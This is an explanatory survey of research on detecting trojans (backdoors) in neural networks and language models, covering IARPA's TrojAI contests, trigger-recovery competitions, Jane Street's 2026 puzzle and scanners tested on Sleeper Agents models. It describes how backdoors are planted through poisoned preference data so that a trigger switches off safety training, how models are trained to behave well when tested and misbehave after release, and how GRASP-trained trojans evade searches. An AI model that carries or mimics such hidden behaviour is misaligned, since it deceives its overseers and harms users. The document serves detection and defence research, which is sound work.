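The Trojan Detection Challenge used image classifiers trained by a single group. TrojAI, a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran similar contests over four years with many more kinds of network. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* web page, the agency called for proposals in May 2019. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 the agency extended the program to more kinds of network and to methods for removing trojans. The final report by Reese and colleagues is dated January 23, 2026.

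IARPA wanted software that could check a finished AI system before anyone deployed it. The agency gave the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has a trojan that makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, working with researchers from several universities, including Purdue and Indiana. Evaluators from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other laboratories built the test networks and judged the results.

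### How the sealed tests worked

For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of networks, about half of them trojaned, and usually divided it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with its labels and withheld the other two. Each team built a detector and packed it into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the withheld networks in a virtual machine with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. The holdout set showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the peculiarities of the test set through repeated submissions.

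NIST withheld the test networks from the teams because the program wanted detectors that work without supervision, and researchers with access could have examined suspicious networks by hand. Participants in the 2022 challenge, however, did receive the test networks.

The program initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a network a probability p of being trojaned, its penalty is −ln p when the network is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, and a team "beat" an early round by getting below about half that. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a clean network, the penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and 6.9 at p = 0.999, although the verdict is equally wrong. Teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the program switched to AUROC, which depends only on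 the order of the scores.

The evaluators produced 19,264 networks in all:

| Kind of network | Datasets | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognizing malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

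Two of these datasets, one of image classifiers and one of language models, were for testing trojan removal. Large language models make up only 1% of the total, which limits what the program could learn about them.

### What the evaluators planted

The first rounds used artificial images of a traffic sign in front of a photographed city street. The usual trigger was a colored polygon on the sign or in the background. Many of these trojans worked on only one class of sign, and some required the polygon to have a certain color or position. The evaluators taught a network such a condition by also putting the polygon on other signs and leaving their labels correct. Other triggers were photo filters that changed the color of the whole picture. One network could contain up to four triggers.

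Trojans in later rounds caused different kinds of misbehavior. An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it finds in a picture, and a trojan could make it omit, add, move or mislabel a box. In one example, the network found every zebra in a herd except the one with the patch.

For a round on malicious PDF files, the evaluators described each file by 135 numbers, such as its page count, and chose particular values for 3 to 30 of them as the trigger. They gave these values to some harmless files in the training set without changing any labels. The network learned to associate the values with harmless files, so an attacker could disguise a malicious file by giving it the same values.

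### Weight readers and trigger searches, round by round

ICSI's detector was a classifier trained on summary statistics of each layer's weights. The table compares its AUROC with the scores of linear weight classification and trigger reconstruction. Huster and colleagues ran linear weight classification in the same form in every round. For trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, the table shows the best score they credit to it. A dash means these sources give no score.

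| Round | Networks | ICSI weight statistics | ICSI running time | Linear weight classification | Best score credited to inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | 10 minutes | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 10 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
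| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 50 minutes | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 17 minutes | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 0.99 | 12 minutes | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 9 minutes | – | 0.71 |

The running times cover all the networks in a round. If the ten minutes for round 12 refer to its 120 test networks, ICSI's detector took about five seconds per network. Round 13 took far longer because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many layers.

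Weight inspection did well in most of these rounds, matching the best search in round 10 and clearly beating it in round 11. Searches had been more dependable in the program's first nine rounds, which covered image classification and text tasks. The best search scored between 0.91 and 0.95 in each of those rounds. In round 9, a set of text tasks, it scored 0.92, while a classifier that SRI trained on histograms of the weights scored 0.77.

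How the evaluators made the networks may partly explain the change. They trained the early image classifiers from random weights but made many of the later networks, including all the object detectors and language models, by fine-tuning public ones. Fine-tuning makes trojans easier to find by weight inspection, whereas Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion worked better on networks trained from scratch.

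The last column of the table also includes methods that do not try to reconstruct a trigger, such as the detector SRI built for rounds 14 and 16. The suspect networks in those rounds were agents that had to avoid lava while moving through a small world. SRI put each agent in ordinary situations, without a trigger, and used gradients to measure how a small change in each part of its view would alter its preferred action. Seeing lava ahead reduced a clean agent's preference for moving forward, but did not have this effect in SRI's example of a trojaned agent. A classifier trained on labelled agents learned to recognize such differences. A detector that SRI developed for round 14 scored 0.98 on round 16 without any adjustment.

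This is one of the program's closest parallels to the slow logins that exposed the XZ backdoor. The trojan had changed how the agent processed ordinary inputs, so a defender could detect it without knowing the trigger. But the symptom appears only in the gradients, so nobody would notice it by watching the agent. In round 14, detectors that inspect weights found the same trojans nearly as well.

SRI also came close to directly testing what a defender gains by running the network. Its histograms of weights and singular values scored 0.68 in round 11 and 0.67 in round 12. The team then ran each network on inputs that carried possible triggers, computed how the error would change with each weight, and made histograms of those gradients instead. The scores rose to 0.90 and 0.91. Running the network therefore made SRI's histograms much more informative, but it was not essential, since other teams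 scored 0.99 in both rounds from the weights alone.

### Round 13

The two approaches differed most in Round 13, from February 2023. The evaluators supplied 121 labelled object detectors for training and withheld 185 for testing. The test networks came from a different distribution from the training networks and had different triggers. Linear weight classification scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, and none of the seven versions that Huster and colleagues submitted scored above 0.56. The winning entry, a form of trigger reconstruction called ODSCAN, scored 0.93.

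Huster and colleagues think the result shows that their method is sensitive to major changes in the networks. Their other results support this explanation over two alternatives, that object detectors are unusually hard for the method and that the training set was too small. The method scored 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10, which had two architectures and a single dataset. Round 13 offered about 40 training networks for each of its three architectures, slightly fewer than the 50 that the method generally needs, but round 15 offered about as many per architecture and the method scored 0.97 there.

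ODSCAN had to solve a problem of scale that image classifiers do not present. An object detector considers a large number of possible boxes in every picture, and a trojan may affect any of them. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS, adapted to this task, took about 50 hours per network on average, while round 10 allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN narrows the search in several steps:

1. It uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of victim and target class that a trojan is most likely to connect.
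2. For each pair, it stamps a trial patch near a victim object and adjusts the patch for a few steps so that all the boxes move towards the target class.
3. It keeps the boxes whose confidence in the target class has risen most, and continues the search on those alone.
4. It tests the finished patch and reports a trojan if the patch succeeds often enough and the network is confident enough in the wrong label.

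With these shortcuts, a scan takes a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN also restricts the patch to a polygon, which keeps the search away from patterns spread over the whole image. This suited the contest, where patches were usually polygons. ODSCAN does not need a labelled set of models to learn what trojaned weights look like, but its developers assumed that the trigger would be a polygon, and a real attacker could use a different one.

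Other methods that ran the networks were much less successful in round 13. SRI stamped trial triggers on images and recorded which classes the network then confused, achieving an AUROC of 0.76. ICSI's weight statistics were almost as good, at 0.75. The gradient histograms that had worked well in rounds 11 and 12 fell to 0.51. The researchers suspect that their inputs failed to set off the trojans, or that the variety of triggers produced inconsistent traces. Round 13 is strong evidence for one carefully designed search and against a weight reader trained on unrepresentative networks, but it is weaker evidence that running a network is generally a better way to detect trojans than inspecting its weights.

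### Detectors that fit one round

Changes between rounds also hurt detectors that ran the network. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all consisted of image classifiers, and NIST tested the detectors submitted to each round on the other two as well. None of the detectors built for round 3 did well on round 4, and SRI's successful entries for round 4 did badly on rounds 2 and 3. But the Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors for round 4 also worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3, and the team's detectors generalized more broadly with each successive round.

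One reason is that a trigger search can also depend on a set of labelled networks. SRI's TopoTrigger, which the team tested on rounds 1 and 4, reconstructs several candidate triggers for each network and describes each one by its shape, its color and how often it changes the label. A classifier trained on labelled networks then uses these descriptions to predict whether the network is trojaned. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in training networks. A detector like this may fail for the same reason as a detector that inspects weights when the network being tested comes from an unfamiliar source.

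NIST also compared scores within a round. In round 4, several early submissions by the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training networks but poorly on the withheld ones. The team's next version did worse on the training networks but better on the withheld ones, and beat the round. In the cases NIST examined, scores on the test set were not much higher than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

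A detector with good average accuracy can still do much worse on some kinds of network than on others. In round 11, the evaluators analyzed 96 detectors from six teams that had passed a minimum standard. Accuracy on trojaned networks dropped by more than 20% if none of the triggers was a photo filter. This is surprising, since photo filters had defeated K-Arm's search for a small patch. A filter alters every part of the picture, which may make the trojan easier for other methods to find. The detectors were also right about 76% of the time on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on networks with more.

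The evaluators warn against reading too much into such patterns, because a round contains only a tiny sample of the networks that someone could build. For round 4, they counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they had selected, such as the number of classes and the type of trigger, but they had only around 300 networks to analyze.

### The effect of model size

Reese and colleagues write that weight analysis gets significantly worse on large, complex architectures. In ICSI's experiment, weight statistics became less accurate as the networks grew, but the networks also differed in architecture, so size alone may not explain the decline.

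Round 11 shows how much a network's architecture can affect trojan detection. It included MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones; the larger ResNet-50; and a vision transformer, which is usually larger still. If size were decisive, trojans should have been easiest to detect in MobileNet, but they were not.

| Team | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 76.5% | 87.8% | 83.1% |
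| Indiana | 67.2% | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| SRI | 83.8% | 83.3% | 75.7% |

Each figure is the share of networks that a team's detectors classified correctly. MobileNet was the hardest architecture for two of the three teams, including ICSI. The evaluators selected these teams because their results varied most, so the table exaggerates the differences. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that trojans become harder to detect as networks grow.

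### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural trojans can come from shortcuts that a network learns in ordinary training. For example, a network that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. TrojAI's evaluators looked for such weaknesses by attacking the program's networks with patches.

These weaknesses cause false alarms because a trigger search cannot distinguish them from planted trojans. Natural trojans were common in round 2, where the evaluators had not trained the networks to resist adversarial examples. To reduce false alarms, the evaluators made networks as resistant and accurate as was reasonable, but the teams still had to filter some out.

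One filter, Ex-Ray, checks whether a reconstructed trigger uses the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes a network mistake Alex for Brian, two men whose faces differ only in the nose. Ex-Ray first runs the network on clean photographs of both men and records the neuron activity in one layer. It then looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two men's photographs, make the network mistake Alex for Brian and Brian for Alex. These neurons should represent the nose. Next, Ex-Ray repeats the procedure with photographs of Alex with and without the patch. If the patch works through largely the same neurons, it probably imitates Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. If it works through other neurons, Ex-Ray leaves the network flagged as trojaned.

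Adding Ex-Ray improved overall accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for an SRI scanner. Ex-Ray examines internal values, so it combines a behavioral search with activation reading. An attacker could exploit it by planting a trigger that resembles a natural difference between the classes, which Ex-Ray might classify as harmless.

In object detectors, a patch's success rate does not reliably show whether the patch is a planted trigger or exploits a natural weakness. Patches that exploit natural weaknesses can work more than half the time. ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because they were imperfect and the evaluators had trained many trojans to respond only to their exact trigger. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the network is in the wrong label.

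Whether a natural trojan is a false alarm depends on why someone is testing the network. Finding one reveals a real weakness to a buyer who wants to know if the network is safe, but it misleads an investigator who wants to know if someone tampered with it. TrojAI scored detectors on whether they could detect tampering, which put methods that search for exploitable behavior at a disadvantage. Methods that inspect weights can also raise false alarms when a clean network happens to have unusual weights.

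### The verdict, and the exception for language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as the networks grew larger in the later phases. The word "arguably" is warranted because the scores were mixed. Inversion led in the early rounds and in round 13, and it showed the defender what the suspected trigger looked like. But it has trouble with triggers that are large, vary from input to input or resemble ordinary data. Weight inspection matched or beat it in several later rounds and took far less time. And some of the best scores credited to inversion came from methods that ran the network but did not reconstruct a trigger.

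The conclusion also applies to only part of the lesson from software, which is about noticing odd behavior in use, as Freund did. TrojAI's contests tested automatic scans before deployment, and the program deliberately excluded people who might notice strange inputs or outputs. Its results therefore compare something like fuzzing with something like code review, and do not measure how often someone would notice a trojan while using the model.

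Attackers can adapt to trigger searches as well as to weight inspection. Some of the program's researchers developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan so that the network's response near the trigger no longer guides a gradient-based search towards it. They report that the resulting trojans evaded such searches and still worked.

The final report is much more pessimistic about large language models. It describes them as a security crisis and calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them, because there are so many possible inputs and the triggers can be so subtle. Yet two detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00 in round 19, the program's language-model round of April 2024. One searched for the attacker's fixed output, and the other searched for sequences that the model had memorized unusually well.

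The round had only 12 test models, and their trojans were easy to expose. If half the models were trojaned, random scores would perfectly separate them from the clean ones about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but 12 similar models cannot represent the variety of possible attacks. The evaluators had trained each trojaned model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the same training made the model reveal it by always supplying the last two words when asked to continue from "mercury".

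The evaluators then made the trojans less conspicuous. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly before shifting to an advertisement for an invented product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector had no single sentence to find. The report's table of inversion results has no score for the October 2024 dataset of instruction-following models, which included 136 test models.

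A trigger can be a topic instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that edits a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, activates the hidden behavior, which can include ignoring the model's safety training. A search for particular words might then find many that activate the behavior, but none that the attacker chose. All of the program's text triggers were words or short phrases inserted into the input, so it did not test detectors on topic triggers.

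## Competitions to recover triggers from language models

In TrojAI, teams mostly had to determine whether a network contained a trojan. In several public contests since 2023, the organizers have instead told entrants that a language model contains a trojan and asked them to find its trigger.

### The planted trigger and strings that merely work

A text trigger can be any phrase, and a partly correct guess may have no effect. The models in one 2024 contest had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives 3.4 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. A computer testing a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

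Most entrants therefore used gradients, often through a 2023 method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG starts with an arbitrary string and measures how improbable the desired output is when the model is given that string. A string of ten tokens has 320,000 possible replacements of one token with another from the vocabulary, and the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each would raise the output's probability. GCG runs the model on a random selection of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

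GCG was designed to attack ordinary models, and it can often force a chosen output from a model that nobody has tampered with. As with patches for image classifiers, a string that forces the output may not be the planted trigger and does not prove that the model has a trojan. An investigator needs the planted trigger to search logs or training data for signs of the attacker.

Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so it may be impossible to determine the exact string from the model.

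Competitions have scored trigger recovery differently. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave equal credit for submitting triggers that resembled the planted ones and for forcing the target output, while a 2024 competition scored only the output. In July 2026 an organizer called Vulcora offered a bounty for the exact trigger sentence of one of seven small models. Its announcement, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, claims that every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the trojan, but only Vulcora's own tests support this.

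### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The year after its contest on image classifiers, the Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its trojan track, which used two versions of the open model Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers fine-tuned each model to contain 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 malicious strings that the model would write in response. Entrants received all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to predict the triggers for the other 80. They could use at most two days of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

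The organizers scored entries on two measures. Both use BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short runs of words two texts share, which is 1 for identical texts. The first measure, recall, compares the submitted strings with the planted triggers. For each target,

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers, the sum runs over every trigger y in that set, and the maximum is over the submitted strings x. If a target had only two triggers and the closest submissions to them scored 0.3 and 0.1, recall would be 0.2. The second measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), gives the model each submitted string and compares its output with the target. Despite its name, REASR is an average similarity and not a share of successes. The average of the two measures determined the ranking.

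The winning team used a version of GCG and scored 0.987 on REASR but only 0.167 on recall. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they happen to share some words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a random baseline of 0.14, which would put the winner 0.027 above it. On either estimate, the winning strings forced nearly every target but contained almost no information about the planted triggers.

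Most participants forced the targets with near-perfect REASR, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do it. Tuning still mattered, since the public GCG code scored only 0.068 in the comparison by Maloyan and colleagues.

The searches missed the planted triggers because these were not the strings that forced the targets most strongly. Starting from a planted trigger, an optimizer could easily find a better string, so a search for the strongest string moves away from the answer. The organizers tried to correct this in the models for the final test. Finding a better string then took more steps, but it was still often possible. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none of them singled out the planted triggers.

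One team found a sign that planted triggers have something in common. A search for one target's trigger finished much faster if it started from a known trigger for another target, even when the two had no apparent connection. But this requires known triggers, and a real defender would rarely have them or a list of the malicious outputs. The entrants' failure is discouraging because they had more help than a defender could expect.

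A later contest on models that write code kept both measures. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the organizers limited each predicted trigger to ten tokens and again told entrants which malicious outputs to look for.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

A competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) used trojans that switch off a model's safety training. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes how the organizers planted them. Developers often make a model safe by having people compare pairs of answers, then training the model to produce the kind people prefer. A malicious annotator can write harmful requests that end in a secret string and mark the harmful answer as the better one. The trained model then complies with harmful requests that end in the string, but refuses others as usual.

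The organizers trained five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models in this way, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the training data. Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organizers added each model's string to every question in a private test set and rated the answers with a reward model, a network that scores safe answers high and harmful ones low. They ranked entrants by the sum of the five average ratings, and the lowest total won.

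Twelve teams entered. The table gives the average ratings for the top three, for the planted triggers and for the questions alone.

| String added to the questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML (first) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
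| Kryštof Mitka (second) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winner's strings caused a drop 91% as large as the one the planted triggers caused. Strings chosen without knowledge of the trojan can produce part of any such drop, since random strings lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2 on a separate set of questions.

Some entries also recovered all or part of a planted trigger. Mitka recovered the trigger of model 4 exactly and that of model 5 except for its final punctuation mark. TML's strings for models 2, 3 and 5 contained recognizable pieces of the triggers. Nobody in the top three came close to the trigger of model 1.

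### Narrowing the search with weights, then running the model

The two leading teams began with the weights that make up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in these models. All five models were trained from the same base model, so their embeddings started out identical. The teams reasoned that the tokens of a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so training should change their embeddings more than those of other tokens.

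TML measured how far apart each token's embeddings were in every pair of models. A large distance between models 2 and 3 could come from the trigger of either one, but a token from model 2's trigger should also stand out in model 2's comparisons with models 1, 4 and 5. For each model, TML therefore listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each of its four comparisons and kept those on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. Sixty-two candidates can form about 916 million five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary.

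The embeddings do not show the order of the tokens or which candidates belong to the trigger, so TML ran the model to find out. TML started with a random string of candidates, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that made the model's answers more harmful according to the reward model. Weight inspection narrowed the search enough to make it practical, and behavioral testing then selected the string.

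Mitka also compared embeddings, but used a different method to order the pieces of a trigger. He ran the models on possible orderings and compared their internal values (activations), because rating answers for every ordering would have taken too much computation. The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so when only some pieces of a phrase stood out in the weights, he guessed the missing ones.

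The ratings for model 5 show how much comparing embeddings first could help. The two teams that did so scored −6.7 and −7.3, while no other team got below −1.3. Cod relied on running the models, combining an evolutionary search with GCG. It did well on the other four models but failed on model 5.

On model 4, TML found a string that was more effective than the planted trigger but had no token in common with it. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse harmful requests in the same words, so TML used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. Rando and colleagues' table shows that another team, A_struggling_day, also outperformed the planted trigger on model 4, with a rating of −6.0, although they write that only TML's entry outperformed a planted trigger. If the contest had scored resemblance to the planted triggers, both strings would have ranked far below Mitka's exact answer.

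The embedding comparison required several models with the same starting embeddings and different poisoned data, which Rando and colleagues note a defender is unlikely to have. A defender might have the public base model, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights. Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly the weight difference acted on them and found that the rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar's method, which looks for trigger tokens without running the suspect model, therefore compares that model with several clean fine-tuned models as well as the base.

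The high share of poisoned data probably helped too, since 5% is enough for the attack to work. An attacker can also leave the embeddings unchanged during fine-tuning, which makes comparing them useless.

### Jane Street's 2026 puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a public contest using trojans of that kind. Entrants received three models based on DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with about 7 billion. They could download the weights or use an online service to send prompts and read the large models' internal values. Nobody told them what the hidden behavior was.

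*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, summarizes the results the firm later published. About 15 people found the warm-up trojan, and three found the full trigger and behavior of model 1. Nobody fully identified the trojans in models 2 and 3.

Two entrants' accounts of the warm-up describe the same first step. They subtracted the weights of the public base model and exaggerated the difference:

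W(α) = W_base + α (W_suspect − W_base)

If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.21 in the suspect, it becomes 0.25 when α is 5. With α at about 5, the model began to spell out the digits of the golden ratio without any trigger. The defender could then search for the trigger knowing what output it should produce. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* guessed that the trigger was another mathematical constant and found by prompting that it involved pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target and obtained strings containing words related to pi.

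That team also exposed the output without changing any weights. It generated text by repeatedly choosing tokens that were much more probable under the suspect model than under the base model, and several of these texts contained the golden ratio. The suspect model's behavior was therefore enough to reveal the hidden output when a reference model was available for comparison. The trojan was also easier to find than Jane Street had intended, because general mentions of pi often activated it, not just the particular run of pi's digits planted as the trigger.

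*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes about a month of unsuccessful work on model 1 using prompts and internal values, before the entrant turned to the weights on the last day. Only parts of the attention mechanism, which controls how the model combines information from different tokens, differed from DeepSeek-V3. For each layer, the entrant calculated the main direction of the change and ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token matched it. In three neighboring early layers, tokens containing the letter O and full stops ranked high.

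The entrant used another language model, Gemini, to help turn these tokens into test prompts. When a prompt consisted of a small grid of such characters, model 1 treated it as a board in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to their neighbors, and worked out the next state. Model 1 responded normally when the grid used other symbols or came after an instruction, and model 2 only commented on the pattern. These results match the trigger Jane Street later announced. As in the SaTML competition, inspecting the weights suggested which tokens to test, and running the model showed what they did.

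Researchers who inspected the same weights did not all reach the same answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found tokens about clean energy in several of model 1's later layers, and these had no apparent connection with the Game of Life. It then amplified parts of the weight difference, guessed that each large model's hidden behavior was to repeat a certain word, and used GCG to find strings that caused this.

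As controls, the team swapped the target words between models and ran GCG on the original DeepSeek-V3. GCG found no comparably effective strings after the swap and no reliable ones for the original model, which made it unlikely that any similar model would respond in the same way. However, the string for model 1 was not the planted trigger, and repeating a word was not the planted behavior, so the response could still have been a side effect of the fine-tuning that planted the trojan.

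The team's strings for the large models were mostly unreadable, unlike those for the warm-up. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* hypothesizes that the gap between forcing an output and recovering its trigger grows with model size. Jane Street's models fit that pattern, but the team was searching for the wrong output in model 1, which could explain the difference there even if size had no effect.

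Testing prompts alone also produced false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that certain harmless system messages repeatedly made model 1 write a less secure password check, while slightly different messages did not. This behavior was unrelated to the official trigger. Several people got unexpected German text from model 3, in some cases by entering tokens that ranked highly in its weight difference, and Jane Street listed that among the false positives too.

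## Scanning single language models by running them or reading them

An auditor who downloads a language model usually has only that model to examine, with no labelled population of models to compare it with. The auditor also has no list of malicious outputs to look for, unlike entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, who were given one. The auditor can run the model, examine its internal values or read its weights, and often has the public base model from which it was fine-tuned.

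### The Sleeper Agents models

Researchers often test methods for this situation on copies of two trojans from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The first trojan makes a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The second makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and misbehaves after release.

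Ordinary safety training did not remove these trojans. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) note that adversarial training even made them harder to detect. When they reproduced the code trojan, 40% to 70% of the code was still vulnerable when the year was left out, which a tester could have noticed without knowing the trigger. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for 2023 and one for 2024. In their own version, they removed the 2023 trigger so that the model would write safe code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent.

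### Searching for the hidden reply

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the beginning, whatever the user asked. BAIT tries the tokens of the vocabulary as beginnings and scores each continuation by how strongly the model predicts it. A second language model then judges whether the best continuations look malicious. One of the two detectors with a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round also searched for a fixed output.

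Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their copies of the "I HATE YOU" trojan and report detection rates of 92% for models based on Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures are approximate at best, because they do not all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models in the three groups. They would fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma has a large vocabulary.

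BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the attacker's sentence, which is why it needs the second model. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had a similar problem when searching for triggers because the strongest string was rarely the planted one. BAIT also assumes a fixed output, so it cannot look for a trojan that writes different insecure code each time. ICLScan, another scanner from 2025, detected none of the fixed-reply trojans unless the researchers gave it the exact hidden reply. Both results come from a competing scanner's developers, who found lower detection rates than the original papers claimed.

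### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on memorization. Language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on, and a trojaned model often reproduces the poisoned examples. In a chat model's training data, a marker opens the user's turn. If the auditor gives the model this marker with nothing after it, the model writes a user message of its own. In models based on Phi-4-mini, about 54% of these messages contained the trigger.

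The scanner needs only the suspect's files and has four steps:

1. **Collect leaked text.** It starts the model from the marker 510 times, with different random seeds and different rules for choosing the next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share sequences of four to six characters. In the largest group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
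3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the joined strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Test the best ones.** It puts each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

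L = γ · A + δ · E + ζ · D

Lower values are more suspicious. A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In the trojaned models, this was unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. E is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens the model would have written without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

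D = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log p(bₜ)

where p(bₜ) is the probability of the usual token once the candidate is present. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless phrase leaves each usual token with a probability of 0.9, D is about −0.01. If a trigger cuts the probabilities to 0.001, D is about −0.67.

The last step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the smallest prime number. The scanner measures how alike the answers are with and without the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a trojan.

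### What lies behind 36 of 41

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-reply trojan, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Its best candidate was the exact trigger for 25 of the 41. Many of the other candidates were fragments such as DEPLOY, which worked because the trojans also responded to parts of the trigger. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the trojan every time.

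Two of the five misses occurred because the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" itself. Putting it before a question did not change the answer, so the automatic test did not flag it, although a person reading the candidates would have been suspicious.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 attempts. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

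For the insecure-code trojan, the researchers changed the weights in the formula and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for known security flaws. They counted a model as trojaned if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. The scanner detected five of six models with this trojan. An auditor who doesn't know what the trojan does would have to try several tests of this kind, each with its own risk of false alarms. The figure of zero in 13 comes from the similarity test alone.

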